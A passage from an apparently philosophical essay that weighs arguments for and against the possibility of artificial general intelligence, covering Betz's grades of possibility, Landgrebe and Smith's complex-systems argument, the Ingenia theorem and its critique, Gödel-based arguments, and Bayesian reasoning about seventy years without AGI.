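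Many possibilities can also have a negligible combined chance if each one is unlikely enough. Suppose someone tosses a coin two trillion times and asks whether any program of at most a trillion bits, run without input, would print the results in order. There are about N = 2^1,000,000,000,000 such programs but N² possible sequences of tosses, so the chance that any of the programs prints the actual sequence is at most about 1 in N.

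Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, criticises a similar step from counts to probabilities in energy research. Two researchers collected 162 scenarios for the world's energy supply and inferred that some renewable sources were more likely than others to play an important role. Betz objects that such inferences assume, without grounds, that all models are equally likely and that the collection is either complete or a random sample of the possible models. Engineers mostly build variants of designs that already work, so the minds they build are not a random sample of the possible ones either.

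A design can also exist in the abstract without anyone being able to find it. Even a thousand yes-or-no choices give about 10^301 designs, far too many to test one by one. Training methods avoid this by improving a design in small steps, but they can reach only the designs those steps lead to. Other designs are easy to find but would take too long to run. For example, a short program could look for a proof of any theorem by trying every string of symbols in order of length. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1,699 strings of 1,000 symbols, so the program would never reach a proof that fills half a page. The number of possible designs is therefore weak evidence of what people could build.

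Yudkowsky's argument also counts against the claims that all advanced AI must be dangerous and that any sufficiently intelligent machine would be kind, because both are universal claims about the same enormous range of designs. Arbital adds that even if most designs have a property we dislike, engineers may still be able to find one that lacks it. People who fear advanced AI can make the narrower claim that most of the systems within reach of present methods would be dangerous, but to support it they need evidence about those methods, which the number of possible minds does not provide.

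### The human brain as an existence proof

A better argument for leaving AGI open starts from an existing example, the human brain. In a speech at the University of Toronto in June 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the brain a biological computer and asked why a digital one could not do the same things, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*. Many experts seem to reason this way. VentureBeat's *The possibility of general AI* reports that a series of them, when asked why they were confident that general AI was possible when nobody knew how to build it, usually replied that people are intelligent machines, so it must be possible to build intelligent machines.

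The core of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human brains have general intelligence.
2. A human brain is a physical system that works entirely according to the laws of nature.
3. Whatever a physical system does is physically possible.
4. So it is physically possible for a physical system to have general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and only the second premise is controversial, because philosophers who believe that the mind is partly non-physical reject it. If that premise is true, general intelligence also does not require much matter or energy, since a human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. The argument defeats any objection that would also make brains impossible, such as the claim that no arrangement of matter could learn a language from as little speech as a child hears.

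The first premise places one limit on the conclusion. A brain has the general intelligence of one person, and no person matches the best specialists in every field, so the brain does not prove that a system matching all of them can exist.

AGI also has to be artificial, so the argument needs a further premise that people could build such a system by design. Natural selection produced the human brain without foresight, which suggests that engineers might be able to produce general intelligence too. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to human brains, and that outcome may have been very unlikely. The fact that it happened on Earth doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence did evolve, however rare such planets are.

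Betz calls the step from "possible" to "achievable" a fallacy. It is possible, for all we know, that the number of sun-like stars in our galaxy is even, but nobody can make it so. In 2011 the conservation group WWF published a scenario in which the whole world ran on renewable energy by 2050, and presented it as evidence that the switch was achievable. In Betz's view, the scenario showed only that the switch was consistent with current knowledge and feasible if many favourable conditions held, which policymakers might be unable to bring about.

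*Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* defends the missing premise. It argues that if a circuit in the brain does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that is useful, then write ordinary code that does the same thing. Engineers would not need to copy every biological detail, just as aircraft designers did not need to copy feathers. This is plausible for functions that researchers can already describe. The claim that they can do it for every function general intelligence requires is a forecast about research, and the existence of the brain does not settle whether it is correct.

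Most critics dispute the inference from brains to digital computers. Built In's *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?* points out that the brain may not compute anything, in which case we have no idea how hard it would be to compute intelligence. It compares this to the n-body problem, which is to predict the paths of several bodies that attract one another by gravity. Mathematicians cannot feasibly find exact solutions, even though planets follow their paths without calculating them.

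The comparison with planetary motion shows that a natural process can take a lot of computation to reproduce, but not that the amount is prohibitive. Astronomers predict the planets' positions very accurately by approximation. AGI would not need an exact solution either, because it would have to perform as well as a person without reproducing any particular person's thoughts, and even two human brains do not work identically.

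The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston* objects that researchers expect a computed model of the mind to be indistinguishable from a mind, even though a computed model of fire or flight is not real fire or flight. This objection has some force against the claim that a computer would be conscious, but less against AGI, which people define by the tasks it can do. A simulated fire doesn't heat a room, but a valid proof printed by a simulated mathematician is still a valid proof. *The modern phlogiston* also asks why nobody has built artificial brain tissue from inorganic materials, so it objects to using computers and leaves other routes to AGI open.

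Some defenders reply that a computer can simulate any physical system, which, even if true, leaves open how much the simulation would cost.

The brain is an existence proof only for intelligence up to human level. There are other reasons to think machines could go further: chess programs have long played better than any person, electronic signals travel much faster than nerve impulses, and a company could run many copies of a system that equalled one person. None of these shows that intelligence could increase a thousandfold within months. VentureBeat also overstates the argument from the brain by granting that general AI is inevitable if people are machines, when the argument shows at most that it is possible.

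### Betz's dilemma

The brain argument gives positive evidence that one kind of system is possible. Most claims about advanced AI have no such demonstration, and forecasters need a rule for handling them. Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, considers this problem for the climate, starting from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between certainty, risk and uncertainty. Forecasters can give reliable probabilities under risk, but under uncertainty they can say only which outcomes are possible. Betz argues that the global climate is a case of uncertainty.

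Forecasters then have to decide what to count as possible. Under *modal inductivism*, an outcome counts as possible only if somebody has shown that it fits our background knowledge. Under *modal falsificationism*, it counts as possible unless somebody has shown that it conflicts with that knowledge. The climate scientist Judith Curry explains in a blog post (Curry, 2019) that this choice also determines who has the burden of proof. Modal inductivism places it on whoever says that the outcome is possible, and modal falsificationism on whoever denies it.

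Modal inductivism can leave out real dangers. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change based its range for future sea-level rise entirely on climate models. Those models omitted a key mechanism, the melting of the polar ice sheets, so the range was too narrow. Inferring that outcomes outside such a range are impossible is a form of the argument from ignorance that Betz calls a "verificationist fallacy". The panel now gives upper limits as well as model results.

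In *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (2009), Betz called modal falsificationism the sounder approach, though he also discussed its limitations. One drawback is that it admits every outcome that nobody has yet refuted, which is more than anyone can plan for. Even supporters of precaution want a stricter test. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that scholars of the precautionary principle agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. Forecasters therefore face a dilemma between a strict rule that misses important possibilities and a permissive one that admits too many unimportant ones.

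Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, avoids the dilemma by distinguishing several kinds of possibility instead of using one label. Somebody may have verified that an outcome is possible, or may only have described it, or may have refuted it. Advanced AI systems can fall into any of these grades:

| Grade | What somebody has shown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | It fits our background knowledge | A manufactured, cell-by-cell working copy of a human brain, at any cost |
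| Merely articulated | Neither that it fits nor that it conflicts | A program on present-day chips that does every desk job better than the employee, for less than the employee's wage |
| Refuted | It conflicts with our background knowledge | An AI system with one half on Earth and the other on Mars, whose halves consult each other and agree within a second |

The possibility of a copied brain counts as verified if our background knowledge includes the premise that brains are purely physical. The original brain shows that the arrangement of cells works, and no known law makes cells behave differently when they are assembled in a factory. Nobody knows how to manufacture such a copy, but that bears on whether it is feasible rather than whether it is possible.

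The desk-job program belongs in the middle grade. Existing systems do part of the work, but nobody has shown that a program could or could not do all of it on present chips at that price. The obstacles Bouchard lists, such as continual learning, are unsolved problems, but they do not conflict with what we know.

The system split between Earth and Mars conflicts with relativity. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, notes that such judgements depend on background knowledge that may be mistaken. If physicists found a way to send signals faster than light, they would have to reconsider that judgement. He also points out that verifying a possibility shows only that a hypothesis is consistent with what we know, which leaves open whether it is true, while refuting one shows that the hypothesis is false, given what we know.

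The grades apply only to outcomes that somebody has thought of. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, some people feared that it would create stable black holes that would swallow the Earth. A safety group replied that no consistent theory allowed such black holes. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe but objects to this reply, because a consistent theory that nobody had yet formulated might allow them. The physicists' other argument covered such theories too. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider produces, and the Earth has survived. Similarly, refuting every known proposal for building AGI would not show that AGI is impossible, since somebody might think of another.

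Betz acknowledges that the scheme raises doubts about standard rules for making decisions. A rule such as "prepare for the worst possible outcome" has no clear meaning if the worst verified outcome is mild and the worst articulated one is a catastrophe.

Curry extends the scheme to six grades with scores from 0 to 1, which she says do not translate directly into probabilities. She classes an outcome as "borderline impossible", with a score below 0.1, if experts seriously disagree about whether it is possible. This is a poor rule for AI because it would rank the desk-job program just above the impossible if some experts thought it could not exist, even if most thought it could.

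### Katzav's criticism

Betz defines an outcome as possible if it is consistent with everything we know. The philosopher Joel Katzav objects, in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2023), that no scientist can check this. Ice-sheet models, for example, cannot include everything researchers know about how ice, ocean and atmosphere affect one another, because computers are not powerful enough. If forecasters had to show that an outcome met Betz's definition before calling it possible, they would have very little to tell governments.

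But Katzav also thinks that an outcome should not be called possible merely because nobody has excluded it. In 2016 the scientists Robert DeConto and David Pollard used a model to argue that collapsing ice cliffs in Antarctica could raise the sea by more than a metre by 2100. Nobody had excluded such a rise beforehand, so if that were enough to make it possible, DeConto and Pollard would not have needed an argument. Their critics challenged the assumption that cliffs taller than about 90 metres would collapse, rather than trying to show that the rise would not happen. They calculated that the limit was about 540 metres if the floating ice in front took days or weeks to disappear. Both sides were evidently arguing about whether the rise was possible, and both thought this required evidence.

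*Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, a later paper by Katzav, gives the example of a six-year-old who wonders whether the neighbours' child hacks into an offline Minecraft world every night while the computer is switched off. Nothing the six-year-old knows about hacking rules this out. Katzav calls this ignorance, and thinks that people who took such possibilities seriously would have too many to consider and would reason badly about them.

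Betz partly answers this, because his scheme puts unverified outcomes in a separate middle grade instead of discarding them. But if hardly any forecast can pass his test, that grade will hold the collapsing cliffs, the midnight hacker, the desk-job program and a machine that someone has just made up.

Katzav's own definition is meant to separate such cases. He calls an outcome possible if nobody knows it to be false and it fits what we know, at least roughly, about "the basic way things are" in the relevant part of the world. By this he means the circumstances there and the laws or mechanisms at work. Anyone who claims an outcome is possible therefore has to show how something like the known mechanisms could produce it.

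Katzav's example is the next ice age. In 1993 researchers used a model with only four variables to show how carbon dioxide could end the cycle of ice ages. They presented the result as an illustration, and Katzav thinks they were right not to claim more. Scientists accepted that emissions might delay the next ice age only after fuller models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice sheets and their interactions had produced such a delay.

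The growth equations that Bostrom and Ord use to model an intelligence explosion resemble the four-variable model. They show how growth could keep accelerating if certain quantities behaved in certain ways, but they leave out most of what determines how AI research proceeds. By Katzav's standard, they illustrate an explosion without establishing that one is possible.

The standard is harder to apply to the desk-job program. Climate modellers have well-tested equations for how air and water move, but AI researchers have no accepted theory of which abilities a given course of training will produce. Supporters could argue that the methods behind today's systems are the relevant mechanism and that extending them would produce the program. Bouchard denies that those methods are enough. Katzav's definition does not resolve this disagreement, but it requires more than the observation that nobody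 has ruled the program out.

In *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, Corey Dethier argues that scientists should interpret climate models probabilistically in at least some cases. He says that doing without probabilities lacks a good motive, conflicts with successful scientific practice and cannot correct known biases. He adds that a simplified model can still be reliable. Katzav replies that the problem is not simplification but that scientists usually cannot tell what a model's past successes imply about its uncertain predictions, because the model is their main tool for finding out.

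Forecasters of AGI have even less evidence to work from than climate scientists, so Katzav's reply is a good reason to distrust precise figures such as Bouchard's 1 in 1,000. But forecasters still need to compare likelihoods, and Betz's grades don't let them do that. A program that does every desk job seems far more likely to exist by 2040 than a manufactured copy of a brain, although only the copy counts as a verified possibility.

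## The view that theory already rules them out

Some authors think AGI belongs in Betz's grade for outcomes that conflict with what we know, along with the system split between Earth and Mars. They argue from the behaviour of complex systems, the difficulty of learning from examples, or the limits of formal logic, rather than from the fact that nobody has built AGI.

### What an impossibility argument has to do

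No program can predict, for every program, whether it will stop. The proof holds whatever method or hardware the predictor uses. An argument that AGI is impossible must likewise cover every system that would count as AGI, including designs that nobody has thought of. A defect in language models is therefore not enough to show that AGI is impossible unless every other possible design shares it.

A theoretical argument against AGI also needs premises that are better supported than the claim that AGI is possible. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises is false, so strong evidence against the conclusion is a reason to reject a premise. A much-repeated calculation from the 1930s, for example, implied that insects cannot fly. People could see insects flying, so they rejected the calculation, which had wrongly treated flapping wings like the fixed wings of an aeroplane.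 The more premises an argument needs, the more likely it is that one is false. If it needs four independent premises and each is 80 percent likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only about 41 percent.

One way to check such an argument is to replace AGI in it with something machines already do. If the reasoning works just as well, at least one premise is false.

### The argument from complex systems

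Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have argued for years that AGI is mathematically impossible, most fully in a book that they first published in 2022. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate their case and answer objections to it. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
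2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which means roughly that their past is not a reliable sample of their future.
3. Mathematical models, including those that machine learning produces, can therefore capture the behaviour of such systems only in part and for limited purposes.
4. A computer can do only what some mathematical model specifies.
5. So no computer can have general intelligence.

A complex system in this sense evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, reacts differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. A mechanical clock has many parts, but it is only complicated, because explicit equations describe what it does. Landgrebe and Smith argue that faster chips would not help, because there is no model to run on them.

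The second step needs a definition. A process is *ergodic* with respect to some quantity X if the average of X over one very long run equals the average over all possible runs:

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it 6,000 times will get about the same average, 3.5, as 6,000 people who roll it once each.

For a process that is not ergodic, Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor over all players is

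½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

so average wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often ends every two rounds with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the earlier amount, which is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round. If everyone starts with 100 dollars, the average after 100 rounds is about 13,150 dollars, while the typical player has about 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for the average, and it tells the rest almost nothing about what will happen to them.

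A machine learning program adjusts a model until its average error on the training examples is small. Theory guarantees a similar error in later use only if the later cases come from the same probability distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition is never met in human life. In their view, both people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so nobody can adequately sample the behaviour that human intelligence produces.

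The gamble does not support this conclusion, because it is non-ergodic and still very easy to model. Anyone who watches one player for fifty rounds can see that wealth always changes by a factor of 1.5 or 0.6, about equally often, and can calculate the whole range of outcomes from that. A program that learned from the amounts of money in the early rounds would fail later, when the amounts are quite different, but one that learned from the ratio of each amount to the previous one would keep working. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they say lack recurrent patterns. Their argument then depends on the lack of patterns rather than on non-ergodicity, and human behaviour has many patterns. They themselves accept that language models produce mostly correct syntax, though they add that the models miss some of its important principles.

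The evidence for the third step also doesn't establish it. If the later cases differ from the training examples, the learning program is no longer guaranteed to work, but it may still work. People have no guarantee either when they apply what they learned as children to a world that has changed. Landgrebe and Smith say the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They are also strict materialists, so they think a physical system does this, and they still need a reason why no computer could do it too.

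### Simulating a brain

Many people think physics supplies a direct answer to Landgrebe and Smith. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. It extends an older thesis by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, that a simple idealised computer can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following a fixed procedure. Deutsch showed that an ordinary computer cannot meet his standard for quantum systems, so the machine in his principle is a quantum computer. The argument then has three steps:

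1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Its state changes according to physical laws. In quantum mechanics, a closed system evolves under the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy.
3. By Deutsch's principle, a quantum computer could simulate this evolution as accurately as anyone likes, so nothing in principle prevents a computer from doing what a brain does.

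Landgrebe and Smith give three replies. First, the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. Second, using it to simulate a brain would require the Hamiltonian and starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles, together with surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with them. Nobody has such a description or could make the measurements. Third, even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events in a non-ergodic system, and could not predict an open environment.

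They are right that the principle is a conjecture. They are also right about measurement, but that point changes their thesis. In the abstract they call AGI "mathematically impossible", whereas in the discussion they assert the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models, which they say is compatible with simulation in principle. The second claim is about what people can do. The difficulty of measurement is a serious obstacle to copying a particular brain particle by particle, but AGI requires only a program that does the tasks as well as a person, by whatever means, just as chess programs were built without measuring a grandmaster's brain.

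The last reply relies on too strict a standard. A simulated person who received the same sights and sounds as a real one would answer questions and solve problems about as well. Neither could predict an open environment, so if that inability rules out the simulation, it also rules out people.

Landgrebe and Smith do better against a second theoretical argument, which draws on the universal approximation theorems. These state that a large enough neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Some people infer that a large enough network could represent intelligent behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorems show that a suitable network exists, but not that training on a finite amount of data would ever find it. They add that the theorems apply to a fixed function over a fixed range of inputs, while new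 inputs keep arising in the real world. Their first objection also applies to the argument from the number of possible minds.

Much of their paper concerns benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies report their models' scores. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using one programming test after examining 138 problems that a strong model had not consistently solved. It found that 59.4 percent of them had serious flaws, and that several companies' models could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, but correct answers to some of the flawed problems were marked wrong, which makes it look worse.

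But Landgrebe and Smith concede that none of this supports their main thesis, that no machine will ever achieve AGI. A bad test shows only that that test could not establish an ability. They call the right conclusion "asymmetric" because the flaws weaken the empirical case for general intelligence without providing a case against its possibility. They also predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training data. The AI-written proofs of old conjectures that appeared the following month count against that prediction, since no training data contained those proofs.

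### Practical and mathematical impossibility

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, had noticed the same shift from "mathematically impossible" to "unobtainable" in their book. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) distinguishes two claims that the book conflates: the "epistemic cannot", that no currently known mathematical method can model complex systems, and the "logical cannot", that no such method can exist. The book endorses the logical claim and gives the stopping problem as an example of mathematical impossibility. Rapaport objects that the book contains no comparable proof and supports the logical claim only with evidence for the epistemic one.

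Much of that evidence consists of projects that have failed or that existing methods cannot handle. The book also cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not happen. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it. If he has read the book correctly, one of the premises behind its conclusion that nobody can build AGI still depends on an absence of evidence. The absence is now the failure to find a certain kind of mathematics rather than the failure to build AGI, but it needs the same scrutiny.

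The closest thing to a proof that Rapaport finds in the book is its remark that any approximation of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". He takes this as a claim about how long the computation would take, but it makes better sense as a claim about the accuracy of forecasts. In weather forecasting, small errors in the starting data grow so fast that a forecast becomes useless after a couple of weeks. Forecasts for tomorrow are still good, though, and forecasters start again each day from new measurements. A machine in conversation could likewise respond to what a person has just said, without having to predict it far in advance.

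Rapaport also thinks the book's standard is too high, because it would require self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. He thinks the question should be whether they have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. He distinguishes *emulating* a person, or going through the same internal steps, from *simulating* one, or producing the same results by any means. In his view, AGI only has to simulate people well enough to fall within the range of human ability. Every model leaves something out, and so do people's senses and thoughts, because people would otherwise be overwhelmed by detail. A balloonist, for example, does not need to track the individual atoms of gas in the balloon.

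Rapaport compares the book's argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. The comparison is fair to the logic, but it makes AGI look more achievable than we know it to be, because rockets are already known to work. His own suggestion, combining machine learning with explicit rules for common sense, may or may not produce AGI. Rapaport sets out only to show that Landgrebe and Smith have not ruled AGI out, and he succeeds, but a failed proof that AGI is impossible is not evidence that it is possible.

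### Conversation as a test case

An earlier version of the argument makes it possible to check the premises against what has happened since. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, reasoned in much the same way that machines cannot master human dialogue, and that AGI is therefore impossible because it requires dialogue. They named three insurmountable obstacles:

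- Dialogue does not meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model.
- It varies as much as human culture and behaviour as a whole, so nobody could ever collect enough examples to train a machine.
- Speakers leave much of what they mean unsaid, so a machine cannot learn the right interpretation from the words alone.

Landgrebe and Smith accepted that machines might one day book haircuts and hotel rooms, because such conversations follow a few patterns, but they thought open-ended social conversation would require AGI. The systems of the time seemed to support this view. On a test with questions such as which American state is the largest by area, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 answered only 4.1 percent correctly. Landgrebe and Smith expected most people to realise quickly that they were talking to a machine.

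People now hold long conversations with GPT-2's successors on almost any subject, even though dialogue is as varied and as full of unspoken meaning as it was in 2019 and no one has developed a new mathematics of complex systems. These successors still learn largely by predicting the next word, but from far more text and with further training. The three obstacles were therefore not enough to prevent such conversations, so at least one of the premises must be false or weaker than the conclusion requires.

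Landgrebe and Smith can reply that they originally claimed only that no machine could master dialogue "in its full generality". Chatbots still misread people and lose track of long conversations. In the 2026 paper, they describe language models as partial models of a complex system, and remark in a footnote that these models are very effective in software engineering when somebody reviews the output carefully. This protects their conclusion but somewhat weakens the argument for it. If partial models can do so much, we can no longer infer their limits from the premises, and they may be able to achieve AGI.

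### The difficulty of learning human behaviour

Rapaport found no proof, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer one for a more limited claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thought may be a form of computation, and that a machine could therefore have it in principle, but they deny that anyone could feasibly produce such a machine by learning from data about human behaviour.

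They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The data contain no errors or bias, and the engineer may use any learning method, present or future. Each item of data pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and n is the maximum length of a situation's description. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

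Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation *s*, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a human might show in that situation. The standard is very low. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 1 percent of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a small margin ε(n). The method only has to work with some probability δ(n). Neither ε nor δ may be negligible, which means that for large n each must stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d.

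Van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia Theorem. It states that this learning problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in time that grows only as a fixed power of n. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, while 2^n, which grows faster than any fixed power of n, is about 10^30. The theorem depends on an unproved conjecture, closely related to P ≠ NP, that some problems have no fast solution even though their answers are easy to check. Nearly all specialists believe this conjecture.

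The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver is given random examples, each a string of n bits with a one-bit label, and is promised that either a short, fast program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The puzzle is to find out which is true. A theorem in Shuichi Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* implies that this is intractable, given the same conjecture.

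Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could then give it the puzzle's examples as if they were situations and behaviours, let it produce a program, and test that program on fresh examples. After enough repetitions, they could conclude that a perfect program exists if the best of the resulting programs beat chance, and that none exists otherwise. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which nobody can do, so there is no such learning method.

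Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that building the mind one capacity at a time would not help, because a fast way of making the parts and putting them together would be a fast way of making the whole.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out a gap between the theorem and this conclusion in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The informal account concerns only the distribution of data that human behaviour produces, but the proof needs a learning method that copes with any distribution a fast program could generate, because only such a method can handle the examples from the puzzle. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still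 be useless on the puzzle. The proof therefore establishes only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known, at least roughly, since the 1980s.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players make legal moves, and the scenes people look at have edges, surfaces and objects. A learning method can exploit such regularities if it has a suitable inductive bias, meaning that its design favours the right kind of pattern. Image-recognition networks, for example, detect the same small shapes in every part of a picture. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can learn to predict the output from examples, but no one has shown that human behaviour is this hard to learn.

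Guerzhoy also applies the kind of check that caused trouble for Landgrebe and Smith, replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, though neural networks have done so since 2012. Guerzhoy's second example is learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which remains easy however large the pictures are. This example also answers a possible objection to the first, that ImageNet is a single collection of fixed size while intractability concerns what happens as problems grow.

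The argument wrongly infers that a particular case is intractable because the hardest cases are. A class of logical puzzles may be intractable even though many of the puzzles in it are simple. Van Rooij and colleagues present their theorem as a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task, because their imagined engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has better data and an easier goal than any real engineer. But as Guerzhoy notes, they also made her task harder in one respect, by requiring success on every distribution, so the limit does not hold.

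Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any calculation with pen and paper, so the record of human behaviour might include data that no method can learn. Guerzhoy considers someone who enciphers messages with a secret random key. No machine could learn to predict the results without the key, but no other person could either, so we could conclude nothing about AGI from the failure. If the data also included the intermediate steps of a person's calculations, learning might become much easier. A successful repair would have to identify an unlearnable part of human behaviour that matters for intelligence, and define "human-like" precisely.

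Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that machines can learn human behaviour. Perhaps nobody will ever find inductive biases good enough for AGI, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

### Gödel's theorem

The oldest of these arguments uses a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. Take any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Then there is a true sentence G that F cannot prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose in books of 1989 and 1994, that a human mathematician can see that G is true, so the mathematician's mind cannot be equivalent to F or to any other such system. The standard reply is that the mathematician can see only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that too. To go further, the mathematician would have to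 know that F is consistent, and nobody is likely to know this about a system complicated enough to match a human mind. Human mathematicians also make mistakes, so their own reasoning may not be consistent. More recently, *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* makes a related argument, that computers can check the proof of Kruskal's tree theorem, a result about infinite sequences of branching diagrams, but cannot construct it. But an exhaustive search would eventually find any proof that a program can check, so finding a proof differs from checking it only in the amount of computation required. Some sceptics about AGI reject the Gödel argument. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, denies that present kinds of neural network can become AGI at any size, but includes an appendix against the Gödel argument.

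### What each argument would rule out

If sound, these arguments would rule out different things. Landgrebe and Smith's point about training data would rule out one method, learning a fixed model from past examples and then relying on it in a changing world. Their wider claim, that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system, would rule out AGI on any computer, but not in every artificial system. In 2019 they wrote that an entity would not need human DNA or neurons to hold a convincing conversation. In their view, anything with real intentions and the ability to change itself, as evolution changed our ancestors over some three million years, might come to do it.

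If the Ingenia Theorem applied to human behaviour in particular, it would rule out the practical project of producing human-like behaviour from human data with resources that anyone could have. AGI would remain possible in principle. The theorem would also not cover systems that learn in other ways, such as chess programs that improve by playing against themselves, which do not play like people and do not need to.

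The Gödel argument is the broadest, since it would apply to every program on any hardware. But Penrose suspected that brains use physical processes that no computer can reproduce, and the argument would not apply to a device that used the same processes.

So none of the three arguments would rule out every machine. Anyone who wanted to do that would have to explain why a cell-by-cell copy of a human brain would fail to think. People who believe the mind is partly non-physical can offer an explanation, but strict materialists such as Landgrebe and Smith cannot.

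## How much seventy years without AGI should change our beliefs

Even if no theory rules out AGI, the historical record may count against it. The field of AI began at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, with machines of human ability among its central aims, and nobody has yet built one that most researchers accept as an example. If building one would have been evidence that AGI is possible, then the failure to build one must be some evidence that it isn't. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong if taken literally. How much the failure counts against AGI depends mainly on how hard one thought the task was to begin with.

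### Why a blank result counts

Let H be a hypothesis and E an observation that somebody may or may not make. Write P(H|E) for the probability of H given E, and P(H|¬E) for its probability given that E did not occur. Then

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|¬E)P(¬E).

Since P(E) and P(¬E) add up to 1, P(H) is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities. Rearranging the equation gives

[P(H|E) − P(H)] × P(E) = [P(H) − P(H|¬E)] × P(¬E).

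If E is neither certain nor impossible, and seeing it would raise one's belief in H, then the left side is positive. The right side is therefore positive too, which means that P(H|¬E) is lower than P(H). So failing to see E must lower one's belief in H.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the rule with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. If an accused woman was afraid, her accusers took this as proof of guilt, and if she was calm, they took that as proof too. Fear and calm cannot both be evidence of guilt. A sceptic who counts every weak AI system as evidence against AGI, but dismisses every strong one as irrelevant, makes the same mistake. So does an enthusiast who treats fast progress as a sign that AGI is near and slow progress as a sign that a breakthrough is coming.

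The rearranged equation also shows why failing to observe evidence for a hypothesis can barely lower its probability. Suppose hypothesis H has a probability of 50 percent, and an observation with a 1 percent chance of occurring would raise that probability to 99 percent. If the observation does not occur, the probability of H falls by only about half a percentage point.

### How much a failed search counts

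Suppose that somebody searches for a thing that exists with prior probability p. The search has detection probability d and never reports a thing that isn't there. It can come back empty in two ways. The thing may exist and escape notice, which has probability p(1 − d), or it may not exist, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − pd, so after a failed search the probability that the thing exists is

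p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If something has a 50 percent chance of existing, and a search would have a 90 percent chance of detecting it if it did, a failed search lowers the probability that it exists to 9 percent. With only a 10 percent chance of detection, a failed search lowers it to 47 percent. The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who began 99 percent sure that the thing existed would still be 91 percent sure after a failed search with the 90 percent detection rate.

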